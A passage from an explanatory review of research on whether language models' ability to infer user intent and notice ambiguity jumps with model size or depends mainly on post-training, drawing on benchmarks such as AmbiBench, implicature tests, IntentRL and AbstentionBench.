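On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, they fitted a curve to each problem, partly using the loss on the correct answers where passes were too rare. They forecast a success rate of 5.987% for the largest model and measured 5.990%. Other forecasts were less exact. On Emoji Movie, a standard example of emergence in which a model has to name a film from a row of emoji, they forecast 0.31% and measured 0.26%.

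This result supports the critics better than a change of metric does, because Hu and colleagues kept the strict pass-or-fail rule. The small models were already improving by that rule, which is the measure users care about, but ordinary tests included too few attempts to detect the improvement.

But measurements with PassUntil also produced curves that the simple formula does not fit. On five of eight BIG-bench tasks that involve learning unusual patterns from examples, improvement sped up as the models grew. Hu and colleagues proved that this cannot be explained by a task having several steps, as the calendar request does. If success on each step follows the formula, success on all of them together can grow no faster than the formula allows, because the hardest step eventually limits the overall success rate.

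They suggest instead that a model may contain two mechanisms for the same task, one of which starts out worse but improves faster with size and eventually takes over. A curve that assumes two mechanisms fit the results better, but it also has more adjustable numbers, and they did not look for the mechanisms inside the models. The tasks resemble those in AmbiBench, so the ability to infer a person's rule from examples could also accelerate with size, even when the measurement is fine enough.

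### Too few points on the graph

A steady rise can also look like a jump when a graph shows only a few models. *AstroMind* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can infer why a spacecraft manoeuvred, for example to keep its position or to approach another satellite. Qwen3 answered 38.10% of these questions correctly at 8 billion parameters and 67.74% at 32 billion. Google's Gemma-3 improved from 25.76% at 4 billion to 56.92% at 27 billion.

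Liu and colleagues say the pattern is consistent with a threshold, but warn that they cannot distinguish a threshold from a steep trend with two sizes per family. If Qwen3 gains the same number of points with every doubling in size, a 16-billion-parameter model would score about 53%. If there is a threshold between 8 and 32 billion parameters, the same model would probably score close to 38% or 68%.

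The test has only 66 questions about intent, so the 30-point gap has a margin of error of roughly 17 points either way. Size was also not the only thing that mattered, since OpenAI's GPT-OSS, with 20 billion parameters, beat the larger Gemma model. The questions are about what a spacecraft is doing, which a model infers from orbital data and intelligence reports, and this is a different task from working out what a user wants.

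More models would help. Berti and colleagues describe an analysis by Sun and Wang (2025) of 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. None of the 12 benchmarks showed a sudden jump with size, though some curves rose and fell in waves. But if each family of models jumps at a different size, an average over many families could still look gradual.

The same survey describes a study by Zhao and colleagues (2026), who trained between 200 and 250 small models at each size on tasks such as counting. The models at a given size differed only in their random starting points. Near the critical size, they split into a group that failed and a group that succeeded. The proportion that succeeded rose smoothly with size, but a graph with one model per size could show either a smooth curve or a jump, depending on the starting points. A company that trains its largest model only once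 sees the result of just one starting point at that size.

### The user needs the whole task done

A partly correct reminder is not much use to the dog's owner. Suppose the assistant gets the dose per kilogram, the times and the end date right but uses the Labrador's weight. The reminder in her calendar then lists 150 mg for a 10 kg terrier that should get 50 mg. With partial credit, the assistant scores 75% for getting three of the four facts right, but the owner would have been better off with no reminder.

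According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Wei defended the earlier reports of emergence on similar grounds, arguing that the right answer is what matters in arithmetic. Partial-credit scores can also be misleading about which answers are close. Berti and colleagues give the example of a model that answers 2724 when the correct sum is 9724. Token edit distance counts this as a single small error, but the answer is off by 7,000.

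In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a post on the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height she can jump rises gradually as she trains, but her chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Barak agrees with the critics this far. But he argues that many real tasks, especially reasoning tasks, consist of steps that must all succeed, and often nobody knows how to divide a task into predictable steps before someone has solved it. The forecaster is then like someone who can see whether the athlete clears the hurdle but can't measure how high she jumps.

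The calendar request is easy to divide into parts because the tester knows which four facts are missing. "Can you sort out my dog's prednisone?" is much harder to divide because there is no agreed list of the inferences that lead to the right reading. The critique therefore seems more useful for requests that leave out needed facts than for requests whose goal is unclear.

In a related objection, Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the 2023 paper does not explain how to predict which metrics will show a jump, or when, so in that sense the abilities are still unpredictable.

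To some extent, the two sides are answering different questions. Critics ask whether the model changes suddenly, while their opponents ask whether the usefulness of its answers does. A developer could find that r has risen steadily over five generations of models and still be right to tell customers that the latest is the first worth using for calendars. The steady measure is better for forecasting, provided the developer knows how to convert it into a pass rate.

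### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Alex Tamkin, the first author of the AmbiBench study, told Quanta Magazine that the 2023 paper was good at separating the parts of multistep tasks. But he added, "We can't say that all of these jumps are a mirage." He thinks research still shows jumps on one-step predictions and under continuous metrics.

Some of the evidence that abrupt jumps also appear under continuous measures is weaker than it looks. Berti and colleagues cite a sudden improvement in French-to-English translation, measured by BLEU, which they treat as a continuous score. BLEU counts short runs of words that a translation shares with a reference version. It gives partial credit, but it drops to zero if no run of four words matches, and simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues show that a slight change in the error rate per token can change the score a lot. Critics who attribute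 abruptness to the measurement would therefore expect jumps in BLEU.

Other cases are harder to attribute to the measurement. The loss threshold that Du and colleagues found on two exams remained when they used metrics that give partial credit. Berti and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Gu and colleagues (2025) trained models on a mixture of web text and invented biographies. The models' knowledge of the biographies changed abruptly at a certain model size and at a certain proportion of biographies in the mixture. Both changes were visible in the loss on unseen text. An all-or-nothing scoring rule cannot have caused them, because the loss is the quantity that critics expect to fall smoothly.

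The weakest assumption in the critics' argument is that loss falls smoothly on the particular task. Scaling laws show only that the average loss over a wide range of text falls smoothly, and Michaud and colleagues' puzzles showed that a smooth average can be made up of many sudden changes. The assumption seems to have been roughly right for GPT-3's arithmetic, but it is still a guess for intent inference.

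### What a continuous metric of intent inference could be

The obvious candidate is the probability that a model gives to the intended reading. In the previous section's example, where the terrier has been to the vet, this is the probability of answering "50 mg". The metric has no threshold, so it can show progress even when the model still gets the answer wrong.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) give a reason for caution about this view in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* Across five model families and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, they measured how closely the score on each question followed training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. They then divided the probability of the right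 answer by the total for all the options, which shows how strongly a model prefers it to the alternatives. The share of questions with a correlation above 0.75 fell to about 40%. Converting to a Brier score made little difference, and accuracy followed compute even less closely. The Brier score, which had made LaMDA's jumps disappear in the 2023 paper, did not make individual questions predictable here.

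Whether a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly depends on the probability it gives to each wrong option as well as to the right one. As models grow, they tend to give more probability to both the right and wrong options, by amounts that vary enormously from question to question. A model that puts 40% on the right one of four options will choose it if the other 60% is spread evenly, at 20% each, but not if all 60% is on one wrong option. Averaging over many questions does not cancel out these variations.

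The same problem could arise with a request involving two dogs. Suppose a small model gives a probability of 10% to the intended answer, "50 mg", and 5% to the other dog's dose, "150 mg", with the rest spread over irrelevant replies. A larger model has learned to answer with a dose, and gives 30% to "50 mg" and 45% to "150 mg". The probability of the intended answer has tripled, but the larger model gives a higher probability to the wrong dog's dose. The raw probability is easier to forecast, but part of its rise shows only that the model has learned what kind of answer to give.

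Measuring the probability of one phrase also misses other correct wordings. The owner would be equally happy with "50 mg", "fifty milligrams" or "five 10 mg tablets". Hu and colleagues give this as a reason for sampling complete answers and checking each one. But a model that produces plausible doses at random will eventually generate "50 mg", and PassUntil would count that as a pass. Hu and colleagues had a similar problem with Emoji Movie and removed the films whose titles are common words. They also restrict the method to tasks on which random guessing scores zero, which rules out most multiple-choice tests.

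The matching Labrador version, where the right answer is 150 mg, offers a way to correct for lucky guesses. The tester works out how strongly the model favours 50 mg over 150 mg in each version and divides one by the other:

context effect = [P(50 mg) / P(150 mg) in the terrier version] ÷ [P(50 mg) / P(150 mg) in the Labrador version]

A model that ignores which dog went to the vet has a context effect of 1, even if it strongly favors the smaller dose. Another model might give the smaller dose odds of 1 to 2 in the terrier version and 1 to 3 in the Labrador version. It favors 150 mg both times and so fails the pair, but its context effect is 1.5, which shows that it has begun to use the information. A better model with odds of 2 to 1 and 1 to 4 gets both right and has a context effect of 8.

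Researchers could plot this number and the ordinary pass rate against model size. If the number rises steadily over the sizes where the pass rate jumps, the jump comes from the scoring. If the number stays at 1 and then suddenly climbs, the threshold view is probably right about this ability. Researchers would need many pairs of requests, because the number depends on the probability of a wrong answer and so is likely to be noisy for any single pair.

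Such a metric would still not measure what the owner cares about, because a model with a context effect of 1.5 gives her terrier the wrong dose. It also works only when a tester can write down the competing answers in advance. In its slides on *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2026), the ReFORM Reading Group raises the broader doubt that many of the abilities people care about may not be smooth functions of single-token probabilities.

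Usefulness may have thresholds of its own. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and in 2023 they knew of no research on whether human judgement changes suddenly as answers improve. The owner might forgive a reminder that comes an hour late but stop using the assistant after one wrong dose. If many users are like her, an assistant could go from useless to useful quite suddenly even though every ability behind it improved steadily.

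## The view that training matters more than size

Supporters and critics of the threshold view disagree about how intent inference improves, but both usually plot it against model size or training compute. Other researchers think such plots leave out too much. Two models of the same size can handle the dog owner's request quite differently if they had different post-training, and a small model sometimes does better than one a hundred times larger. These researchers think each kind of post-training produces its own curve, so no single curve describes how intent inference changes with scale.

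### A small model that people preferred

The best-known example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3 in three steps, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). First, contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those responses. The contractors then ranked several outputs for each of a larger set of prompts, and a second model learned to predict their rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded GPT-3 for outputs that the second model scored highly.

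Raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. This fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions, so some of the difference came from GPT-3's default behavior rather than a lack of ability.

The comparison is only indirect evidence of how well models infer intent, since raters also care about accuracy and tone. Ouyang and colleagues told the raters to infer what the writer of each prompt wanted, but also to skip any prompt with a very unclear task, which removed the hardest cases. The raters had not written most of the prompts, so they may sometimes have rewarded a reading that the user did not intend. They agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons.

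### Two rules that fit the same examples

AmbiBench, the test that Tamkin and colleagues built, measures intent inference more directly. Each of its six tasks is based on one feature of a sentence, and the features come in three pairs. The first pair is whether the subject is a human or an animal and whether the place is indoors or outdoors. The second is whether the sentence mentions a religious or a secular leader and whether it begins with "he" or "she". The third is whether the sentence contains a proper name and whether it contains a negation.

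In the first experiment, the model sees two labelled sentences and has to label a third:

| Sentence | Subject | Place | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hawk is in the canyon | animal | outdoors | X |
| The director is in the museum | human | indoors | Y |
| The hiker is in the meadow | human | outdoors | ? |

The hiker sentence should get an X if X stands for an outdoor place, but a Y if X stands for an animal. Only the instruction can determine which label is correct. The informative version names the feature, for instance by telling the model to output X if the sentence mentions an outdoor location. The uninformative version states only that the category is withheld, so the model has to guess.

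Tamkin and colleagues tested each model on 720 prompts with each kind of instruction. They also recruited people online and gave each person a single prompt, so that nobody could learn from earlier prompts. With informative instructions, people were right every time on five of the six tasks, although only 33 people took this version, five or six per task. Two of OpenAI's models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, did almost as well. Both were very large and had been trained with human feedback. All the other models did relatively poorly, including very large ones without feedback training and smaller ones with it.

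When the instruction withheld the category, people and many of the models scored about 50%, as they should. But people were right every time on negation, without being told the rule. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that a negation stands out more to people than to models. Inferring what someone wants may depend partly on noticing the same things they do, and more careful reasoning would not necessarily help a model notice them.

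The second experiment withheld the category throughout and gave up to 20 examples, with the right label shown after each. This time there were 96 human participants, 16 for each feature. Tamkin and colleagues also calculated the score of an ideal learner, which they call a Bayesian oracle. It guesses until the examples rule out one of the two features and makes no mistakes after that. Both features vary at random, so each example after the first has a 50% chance of separating them. After n examples, the oracle's expected accuracy is therefore

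accuracy = 1 − (1/2)^n

That is 75% after two examples and 97% after five. Every model fell well short of this. Text-davinci-002 still did significantly better than the human participants, although some of them may have grown tired or distracted over the course of 20 examples.

### Size helped one group and hurt the other

The results for the other OpenAI models are harder to explain by any simple effect of scale. Without feedback training, the GPT-3 model curie (6.7 billion parameters) reliably beat the larger davinci (175 billion) and did about as well as people. Feedback training made curie worse and davinci much better.

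A researcher who tested only the untuned models would therefore conclude that intent inference declines with size, while one who tested only the tuned models would see a large rise at the top of the range and might call it emergent. Both would be reading their graphs correctly, because the effect of size depends on whether the model has been tuned. Statisticians call this an interaction. When an interaction is this strong, it makes little sense to ask whether training or size matters more.

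The interaction is less certain than it looks, because OpenAI had not published the sizes of its tuned models or their training data. The tuned curie model was version 001, while the two successful davinci models were versions 002 and 003. OpenAI may have improved its methods between versions, in which case part of the apparent effect of size comes from better training. By the end of the 20 examples, even the smallest of the smaller models always answered with an X or a Y, so their problem was not the answer format.

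The kind of post-training also mattered. T0++, an 11-billion-parameter model tuned on many tasks with written instructions, gave invalid answers in one of the two prompt layouts and scored close to chance in the other.

### 272 ambiguous prompts

Tamkin and colleagues wondered how the tuned davinci models had learned to choose between rules that fit the same examples, since OpenAI had trained them to follow instructions, not to make such choices. The models may have learned this from their training data. Ouyang and colleagues report that contractors wrote some prompts consisting of an instruction and several worked examples. If some of those instructions were vague, the model would have had to rely on the examples.

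To test this idea, Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned the base davinci model on 272 AmbiBench prompts from four of the six tasks and tested it on the other two, repeating this for every pair of tasks. Each time, the fine-tuned model matched text-davinci-002, and it appeared to do better over the first eight examples. For comparison, they fine-tuned davinci on similar prompts that were never ambiguous because only one feature varied, for example with both humans and animals but only indoor places. This did not improve the model's performance.

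This is the best evidence in the study, because size, architecture and pre-training were the same in both cases and only the ambiguity of the prompts differed. But the test sentences came from templates much like those in training, so the model may have learned something specific to this format. The researchers also fine-tuned only davinci, so it is unclear whether curie would have learned the same thing.

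They explored a more practical case with text-davinci-002. An employee asks the model to write commands that create online storage for named colleagues, and gives two examples, both with Japanese names and a data centre in Japan. The next colleague's name is not Japanese, and the employee has not said whether the location should change. The model chose a different location far more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. After one more example with a name of the same origin, it handled other such names almost perfectly. A user who did not read the commands closely could easily miss such a guess.

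Models that chose the right label also could not always state the rule, which they would need to do to check their guess with the user. When asked to name the withheld category after 20 examples, the two best models sometimes succeeded with religious leaders and proper names but struggled with the other features.

### "I have to work"

People often answer questions indirectly. If Esther asks Juan whether he can come to her party on Friday and he replies "I have to work", she understands that he isn't coming. Linguists call this kind of unstated meaning an implicature. In *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022) tested whether models understand such replies.

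The researchers used 600 short exchanges in which the reply implies yes or no. They wrote two versions of a sentence about each exchange, one ending with "which means no" and the other with "which means yes". A model was correct if it gave a higher probability to the version that matched the reply's meaning, so random guessing would score 50%. To reduce the effect of wording, the researchers averaged the results over six prompt templates. Probabilities were not available for GPT-4 and ChatGPT, so those models had to write "yes" or "no" instead.

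| Model | Post-training | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion | none | 57.7% | 68.7% |
| Cohere, 52 billion | none | 58.5% | 65.1% |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion | one instruction per dataset | 60.8% | 61.7% |
| Cohere-command, 52 billion | a new instruction for each example | 60.2% | 75.4% |
| text-davinci-001, size undisclosed | a new instruction for each example | 72.3% | 74.5% |
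| GPT-4, size undisclosed | a new instruction for each example | 81.8% | 82.0% |

People averaged 86.2%, while the base models scored between 51% and 61% without examples in the prompt, whatever their size. Tuning on standard datasets, with one instruction for each dataset, barely helped. The models that did well had learned from data in which each example had its own instruction. Ruis and colleagues suspect that this variety helped because each example was in effect a new task.

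OpenAI and Cohere have not published all the details of their training, so this explanation is uncertain. The two Cohere models are the best comparison because one is a tuned version of the other. They scored almost the same without examples, but with five examples the tuned model scored ten points higher. Most of its gain came from the first example, which raised its score from 60.2% to 72.8%. The score did not fall when the researchers gave the examples random labels, so the examples had mainly shown the model how to answer. It could already interpret many of the replies, but this did not show in the test without examples.

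Size still mattered among the tuned models. OpenAI's 001 series came in four sizes, which scored 56.5%, 64.5%, 69.0% and 72.3% without examples, from smallest to largest. The gains of 8.0, 4.5 and 3.3 points show no sudden rise. If the tuned models were the same sizes as the GPT-3 models they were named after, the last and smallest gain came with a 26-fold increase in parameters. None of the base models improved significantly with size on the same test, although some did when given examples. As in AmbiBench, more parameters helped models more when they had the right post-training.

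GPT-4 reached 86.5%, about the human average, when it was given five worked examples with written reasoning and then wrote out its own. In one of the exchanges, someone asks whether there is a bus to the station and is told, "You can't rely on it." Models repeatedly interpreted this as no. When GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning, it usually gave the correct interpretation, that there was a bus but it might not turn up on time. However, written reasoning lowered text-davinci-001's score from 74.5% to 67.3%.

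### Why the forecasts of 642 and 125 billion parameters are weak

Ruis and colleagues also estimated how large a model would need to be to match people. With five examples, GPT-3 gained about 0.04 percentage points per billion parameters between its 6.7-billion and 175-billion versions. Cohere's tuned model gained about 0.15 points per billion between 6 and 52 billion. If these trends continued, GPT-3 would reach the human average at 642 billion parameters and the Cohere model at 125 billion.

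The ratio between these two numbers is weak evidence that training matters more than size, because each forecast extends a straight line through only two models, and two points cannot show whether the relationship is a straight line. If accuracy instead rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in size, as Trott and colleagues described their false-belief scores, the forecasts from the same data become roughly 1.5 trillion parameters for the Cohere model and over a thousand trillion for GPT-3. Both calculations also assume that the models differ only in their number of parameters.

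That assumption has already proved wrong for newer base models. In *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on such models without examples. OLMo-2, with 32 billion parameters, scored 75.5%, almost 18 points more than GPT-3, though it has less than a fifth as many parameters. Even a Qwen3 base model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 63.8%. The claim that base models stay near 60% was true of the models available in 2022 but not of base models in general.

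Yu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the amount and quality of pre-training text. Qwen3 learned from 36 trillion tokens, and the OLMo-2 models from 4 to 6 trillion. This explanation counts against the idea that the ability comes mainly from post-training, but it supports the broader complaint about curves that show only parameter counts. Newer models may also have improved partly because they had already seen the exchanges, which come from a dataset published in 2020.

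### The same models before and after training

Most of these comparisons use commercial models whose training is secret. Yu and colleagues avoided much of this problem by testing open models at three stages: after pre-training, after fine-tuning on instructions and good answers, and after further training on human preferences. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote pairs of replies that mean roughly the same thing but suggest different attitudes, and the researchers checked each pair and kept about half. For example, a colleague who is asked whether she is going to the gym might admit that she has been slacking off, or she might joke, "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" Each model has to explain what the speaker intends by each reply and why she might choose it over the other.

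GPT-4.1 graded the explanations out of ten. Base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged about six, while most fully trained models scored eight or more. In direct comparisons, the fully trained OLMo-2 beat its own base model 89% of the time at 7 billion parameters and 86% at 32 billion. Size also helped, as the 70-billion-parameter Llama base model beat the 8-billion one in 66% of comparisons.

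The middle stage, fine-tuning on instructions, improved the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, which beat its base model 73% of the time, but the 32-billion-parameter version lost to its base model in 57% of comparisons. This is the reverse of AmbiBench, where feedback training harmed the smaller model and helped the larger one. The effect of post-training seems to depend on the method as well as on size, so the AmbiBench pattern can't be assumed to hold generally.

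These results rely on an AI judge, which may partly reward well-organised writing, although it agreed fairly well with human raters on a sample of the answers. Another limitation is that the models had to explain a remark, and a model might explain an indirect request well without acting on it.

Two recent tests suggest that training still matters and that models have not mastered implied meaning. *DRInQ* (2026) tested 12 models on replies whose meaning depends on context. The GPT and DeepSeek reasoning models did better than the chat models from the same families. The models often read too much into small details. In one case, a parent looked sheepish when repeating a request. People attributed this to awkwardness, while a model interpreted it as regret over an earlier decision.

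In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (2026), several open models matched people on standard examples, such as taking "some" to mean "not all". On naturally occurring examples, all but the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 did worse than random guessing. Llama 3.3 and one other model got every "some" question right even without seeing the sentence it was about, so a perfect score on those questions is not evidence that a model inferred anything from what the speaker said.

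### Training a small model on ambiguity

Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained models specifically to recognise several readings of a request. If someone asks a film database for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the budget might apply to both genres or only to the thrillers. Their model lists each reading with the database query that answers it, instead of asking which one the user means.

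They trained it with a reinforcement learning method called IntentRL. When a request is ambiguous, the reward is the share of the valid answers that the model finds. When a request is clear, the reward is the share of the model's answers that are correct, so inventing extra readings lowers the reward. The method needs only the valid answers to each request, so nobody has to write out the interpretations.

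Saparina and Lapata's main model was Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters. They compared it with the same model before this training and with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, prompting both comparison models to look for several readings. The table gives the percentage of ambiguous requests for which each model found every valid answer. Ambrosia and AmbiQT contain database requests, while Abg-CoQA contains questions about a passage of text. The model tested on AmbiQT had trained only on Ambrosia.

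| Model | Ambrosia | Abg-CoQA | AmbiQT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, prompted | 3.8% | 45.5% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3 235B, prompted | 18.3% | 45.5% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3 4B, after IntentRL | 74.1% | 61.0% | 49.1% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 16.0% on Ambrosia at its highest reasoning setting, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 14.5%. The small model leads on this test partly because it was trained on requests from the same collection. Ordinary fine-tuning on those requests raised the score to 58.8%, but the fine-tuned model found all the answers for only 9.1% of AmbiQT requests, no better than before fine-tuning. The AmbiQT column is therefore a fairer guide. Going from 4 to 235 billion parameters added 29 points there and IntentRL added 40, so training helped more than a very large increase in size, though size also helped a lot. Saparina and Lapata did not try the training on the 235-billion-parameter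 model, which might then have scored even higher.

The mix of training data had a large effect. The Ambrosia training set contains more than twice as many clear requests as ambiguous ones. When the researchers trained on it unchanged, the model found all the answers for 9.2% of ambiguous requests. When they repeated the ambiguous requests until these outnumbered the clear ones three to one, the model found all the answers for 74.1%. Its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam benchmark, was almost the same before training (80.0%) and after (80.2%). A forecaster could not have predicted from the model's size, pre-training and exam results whether it would reach 9% or 74%.

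IntentRL also worked on two other models. On Ambrosia, it raised the 4-billion-parameter Gemma3 from 2.3% to 69.5% and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 2.3% to 71.8%. This shows that the benefit isn't limited to one company's model, but the range of 4 to 8 billion parameters is too narrow to show whether the benefit grows with size. The trained models also make mistakes on clear requests. On Abg-CoQA's unambiguous questions, only 41% of the answers the trained Qwen3 model listed were correct, about the same as before training. Saparina and Lapata argue that in risky situations, listing too many readings is better than silently choosing a wrong one.

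They also warn that IntentRL needs a reasonably strong model to start with. It samples 16 responses to each request and learns from the differences between their rewards. If the attempts are independent, a model that finds a valid answer in 10% of them will succeed at least once in 81% of such groups. With a success rate of 1%, that happens in only 15% of groups, and the model learns nothing from most of the others. Post-training could therefore create a threshold of its own. Two models might differ only slightly beforehand, yet one would succeed often enough early on to improve quickly while the other hardly improved.

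### Does training add the ability or bring it out?

People who think scale matters most can reasonably reply that the fine-tuning on AmbiBench used 272 prompts, while pre-training uses trillions of tokens. So few prompts seem unlikely to have taught a model to infer intentions. More likely, pre-training had already supplied the ability and the prompts taught the model to use it. A more general version of this idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis, holds that models gain almost all their knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and that later training mostly teaches them which style of response to use.

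Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure how much information a model still needs to do a task. They look for the shortest program that gets a given score on the task when it can use the model. The program's length includes any prompts, training data or changes to the model's parameters. If a very short program is enough, most of what the task requires must already be in the model.

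Before post-training, the three models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of school maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about half a kilobyte, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. The study also tested a 7-billion-parameter model on following instructions. With random parameters, no program tried raised its score above 26.6%. After pre-training, the best score was 68.5%, but reaching it took a program of about three megabytes. After post-training, making the program longer than about one kilobyte had little effect. Pre-training made a good score possible, and post-training greatly shortened the program needed to get one.

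By this standard, the AmbiBench prompts are tiny. All 272 would take up about 150 kilobytes of text, much of it repeated from templates. However, Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested models on explicit instructions, and the models' post-training had included practice data for both tasks. In one of the smaller models, post-training also raised the best score the researchers could obtain on instructions from 49.6% to 70.5%, so it did more than make existing abilities easier to reach.

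Other evidence also suggests that the hypothesis is only partly right. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to isolate the superficial part of post-training and add it to a base model. This reproduced the gains in safety, but the fully trained model remained better at maths and at avoiding common falsehoods. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that the method changed only the model's last layer, and that knowledge in other layers may be just as easy to bring out.

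Saparina and Lapata looked for hidden ability more directly. If an untrained model could already recognize both readings of a request, some of its answers should follow one and some the other. They sampled ten answers from the untrained Qwen3 to each ambiguous Ambrosia request, and no set of ten included every valid answer. They conclude that training taught the model to consider different readings. This seems too strong, because a model can represent a second reading internally and still almost never act on it. The result does show that any hidden ability was of no practical use before training.

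There are also tasks where size clearly matters more than feedback training. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) describes a test in which models received written feedback on a sentence and had to remove the offensive words. The untuned 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time and the tuned version 35.6%. No smaller model, tuned or not, got above 9%.

The interaction between model size and feedback training in AmbiBench supports a modest form of the reply. Feedback training helped davinci but not the smaller curie, as one would expect if size provides something that the training then uses. If the training had supplied the whole ability, it should have helped both models. That so few prompts worked with davinci also suggests that size contributes. But an equal number of control prompts had no effect, so davinci needed practice with ambiguity, not just a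 reminder of the format.

The interaction also creates a problem for anyone who wants to plot performance against scale and treat training as a detail. Before feedback training, davinci did worse than the smaller curie. If size had given davinci a greater hidden ability, the base models' scores did not show it, and a developer comparing them would have expected curie to make the better assistant.

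A better experiment would give the same post-training to base models of many sizes. Using the two-dog requests from the previous section, researchers could measure each model's context effect (how much the details of the conversation shift it towards the right dose) before and after the training. The models with the largest context effects beforehand should improve most if post-training only brings out existing ability. If models that start with no context effect improve just as much, the training has added a new ability.

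## Does ambiguity detection improve with model size?

If the owner has never mentioned her terrier's weight, the assistant cannot work out the right dose, however well it infers her intent. It has to notice that the weight is missing. Two large tests gave different results on whether bigger models are better at noticing missing information. Kirichenko and colleagues found almost no difference between small and large models on AbstentionBench. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ClarifyMT-Bench*, found that larger models consistently did better in conversations of two or three turns. Both teams tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, so the choice of models cannot explain the difference.

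### A flat line across three sizes of Llama

AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets. Most already existed, but the researchers made three by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary maths and science problems. The questions fall into six groups, two of which concern underspecified requests. In questions with underspecified context, the background material lacks a detail, as when a word problem leaves out a price. In questions with underspecified intent, the question itself lacks a detail, as when someone asks about a national record without naming the country. The other four groups cover questions nobody can answer, false premises, matters of opinion, and events too recent for the model to know about.

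The main score is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains. Llama 3.1 8B judged whether each reply was an abstention, and it agreed with human annotators on 88% of a test sample. It caught 83% of the real abstentions and, based on its other published scores, wrongly counted about 9% of direct answers as abstentions. If it makes these errors equally often for every model, they would shrink a true difference between two models by about a quarter, which is too little to hide a clear rise in recall with model size.

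The table gives average recall for models that all started from Llama 3.1. Tülu 3 is an openly published post-training recipe with three stages, each building on the one before.

| Post-training | 8 billion | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 44% | 49% | not tested |
| Meta's own | 66% | 64% | 68% |
| Tülu 3, imitating good answers | 43% | 57% | not tested |
| Tülu 3, then preferences between answers | 53% | 67% | not tested |
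| Tülu 3, then rewards for checkable answers | 51% | 66% | not tested |

Kirichenko and colleagues base their conclusion about scale on the models with Meta's post-training, where a fiftyfold increase in parameters added two points. But among the Tülu models, the 70-billion-parameter model abstained correctly 14 or 15 points more often than the 8-billion one at every stage of training. Meta's post-training, unlike Tülu's, seems to have brought its smallest model level with the larger ones, so the small gain may reflect that training more than size. However, the Tülu training data included examples from CoCoNot, one of the collections in the benchmark, and the larger model may have learned more from them.

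The average also covers a lot besides ambiguity. The benchmark has 30 sets of questions if subsets are counted separately, of which 12 test underspecified context and only three test underspecified intent. If each set counts equally, a model could gain 20 points on each of the three intent sets and raise its average by only two points. A flat average is therefore weak evidence that models do not improve at detecting unclear intent.

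### Training moved the scores more than size did

In the Tülu models, learning to imitate good answers and then learning from preferences improved abstention in most of the six groups. The exception was underspecified context, where recall dropped sharply at the imitation stage. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that open training collections contain few underspecified requests, so the model is trained on many examples of answering and hardly any of pointing out missing information. The last stage of post-training, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, lowered average recall slightly at both sizes.

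Training for long reasoning had a much larger effect. The researchers compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they came from. Recall fell from 66% to 46% in a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its R1 model, and from 71% to 43% in s1.1, a version of Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters. The average drop, which the paper reports as 24%, is 24 percentage points, or about a third of the models' correct abstentions. When s1.1 could reason for longer, its accuracy on answerable problems rose, but its abstention stayed level on one set of maths problems and got worse on another. The models often expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a definite answer.

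Reasoning does not always have this effect. OpenAI's o1 abstained about as often as the ordinary models did. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that further reinforcement learning made two reasoning models abstain more often on underspecified questions. The rate rose from 21.1% to 63.6% for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, and from 18.6% to 52.7% for a DeepSeek model with 14 billion. Presumably the outcome depends on whether the training rewards a model for declining to answer when it should. Training changed these scores by 20 to 40 points while size stayed the same, far more than any difference between sizes in AbstentionBench.

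### A rising line in longer conversations

ClarifyMT-Bench starts from 1,020 ambiguous requests, 85 for each of 12 kinds of ambiguity. "Tell me how to reach London", for instance, leaves out the starting point. Language models wrote many of the requests, and human annotators removed the poor ones. Each request begins six conversations, each with a different simulated user, for a total of 6,120. One user answers the model's question precisely and another refuses to answer. The other four are vague, change the subject, contradict themselves or say something false.

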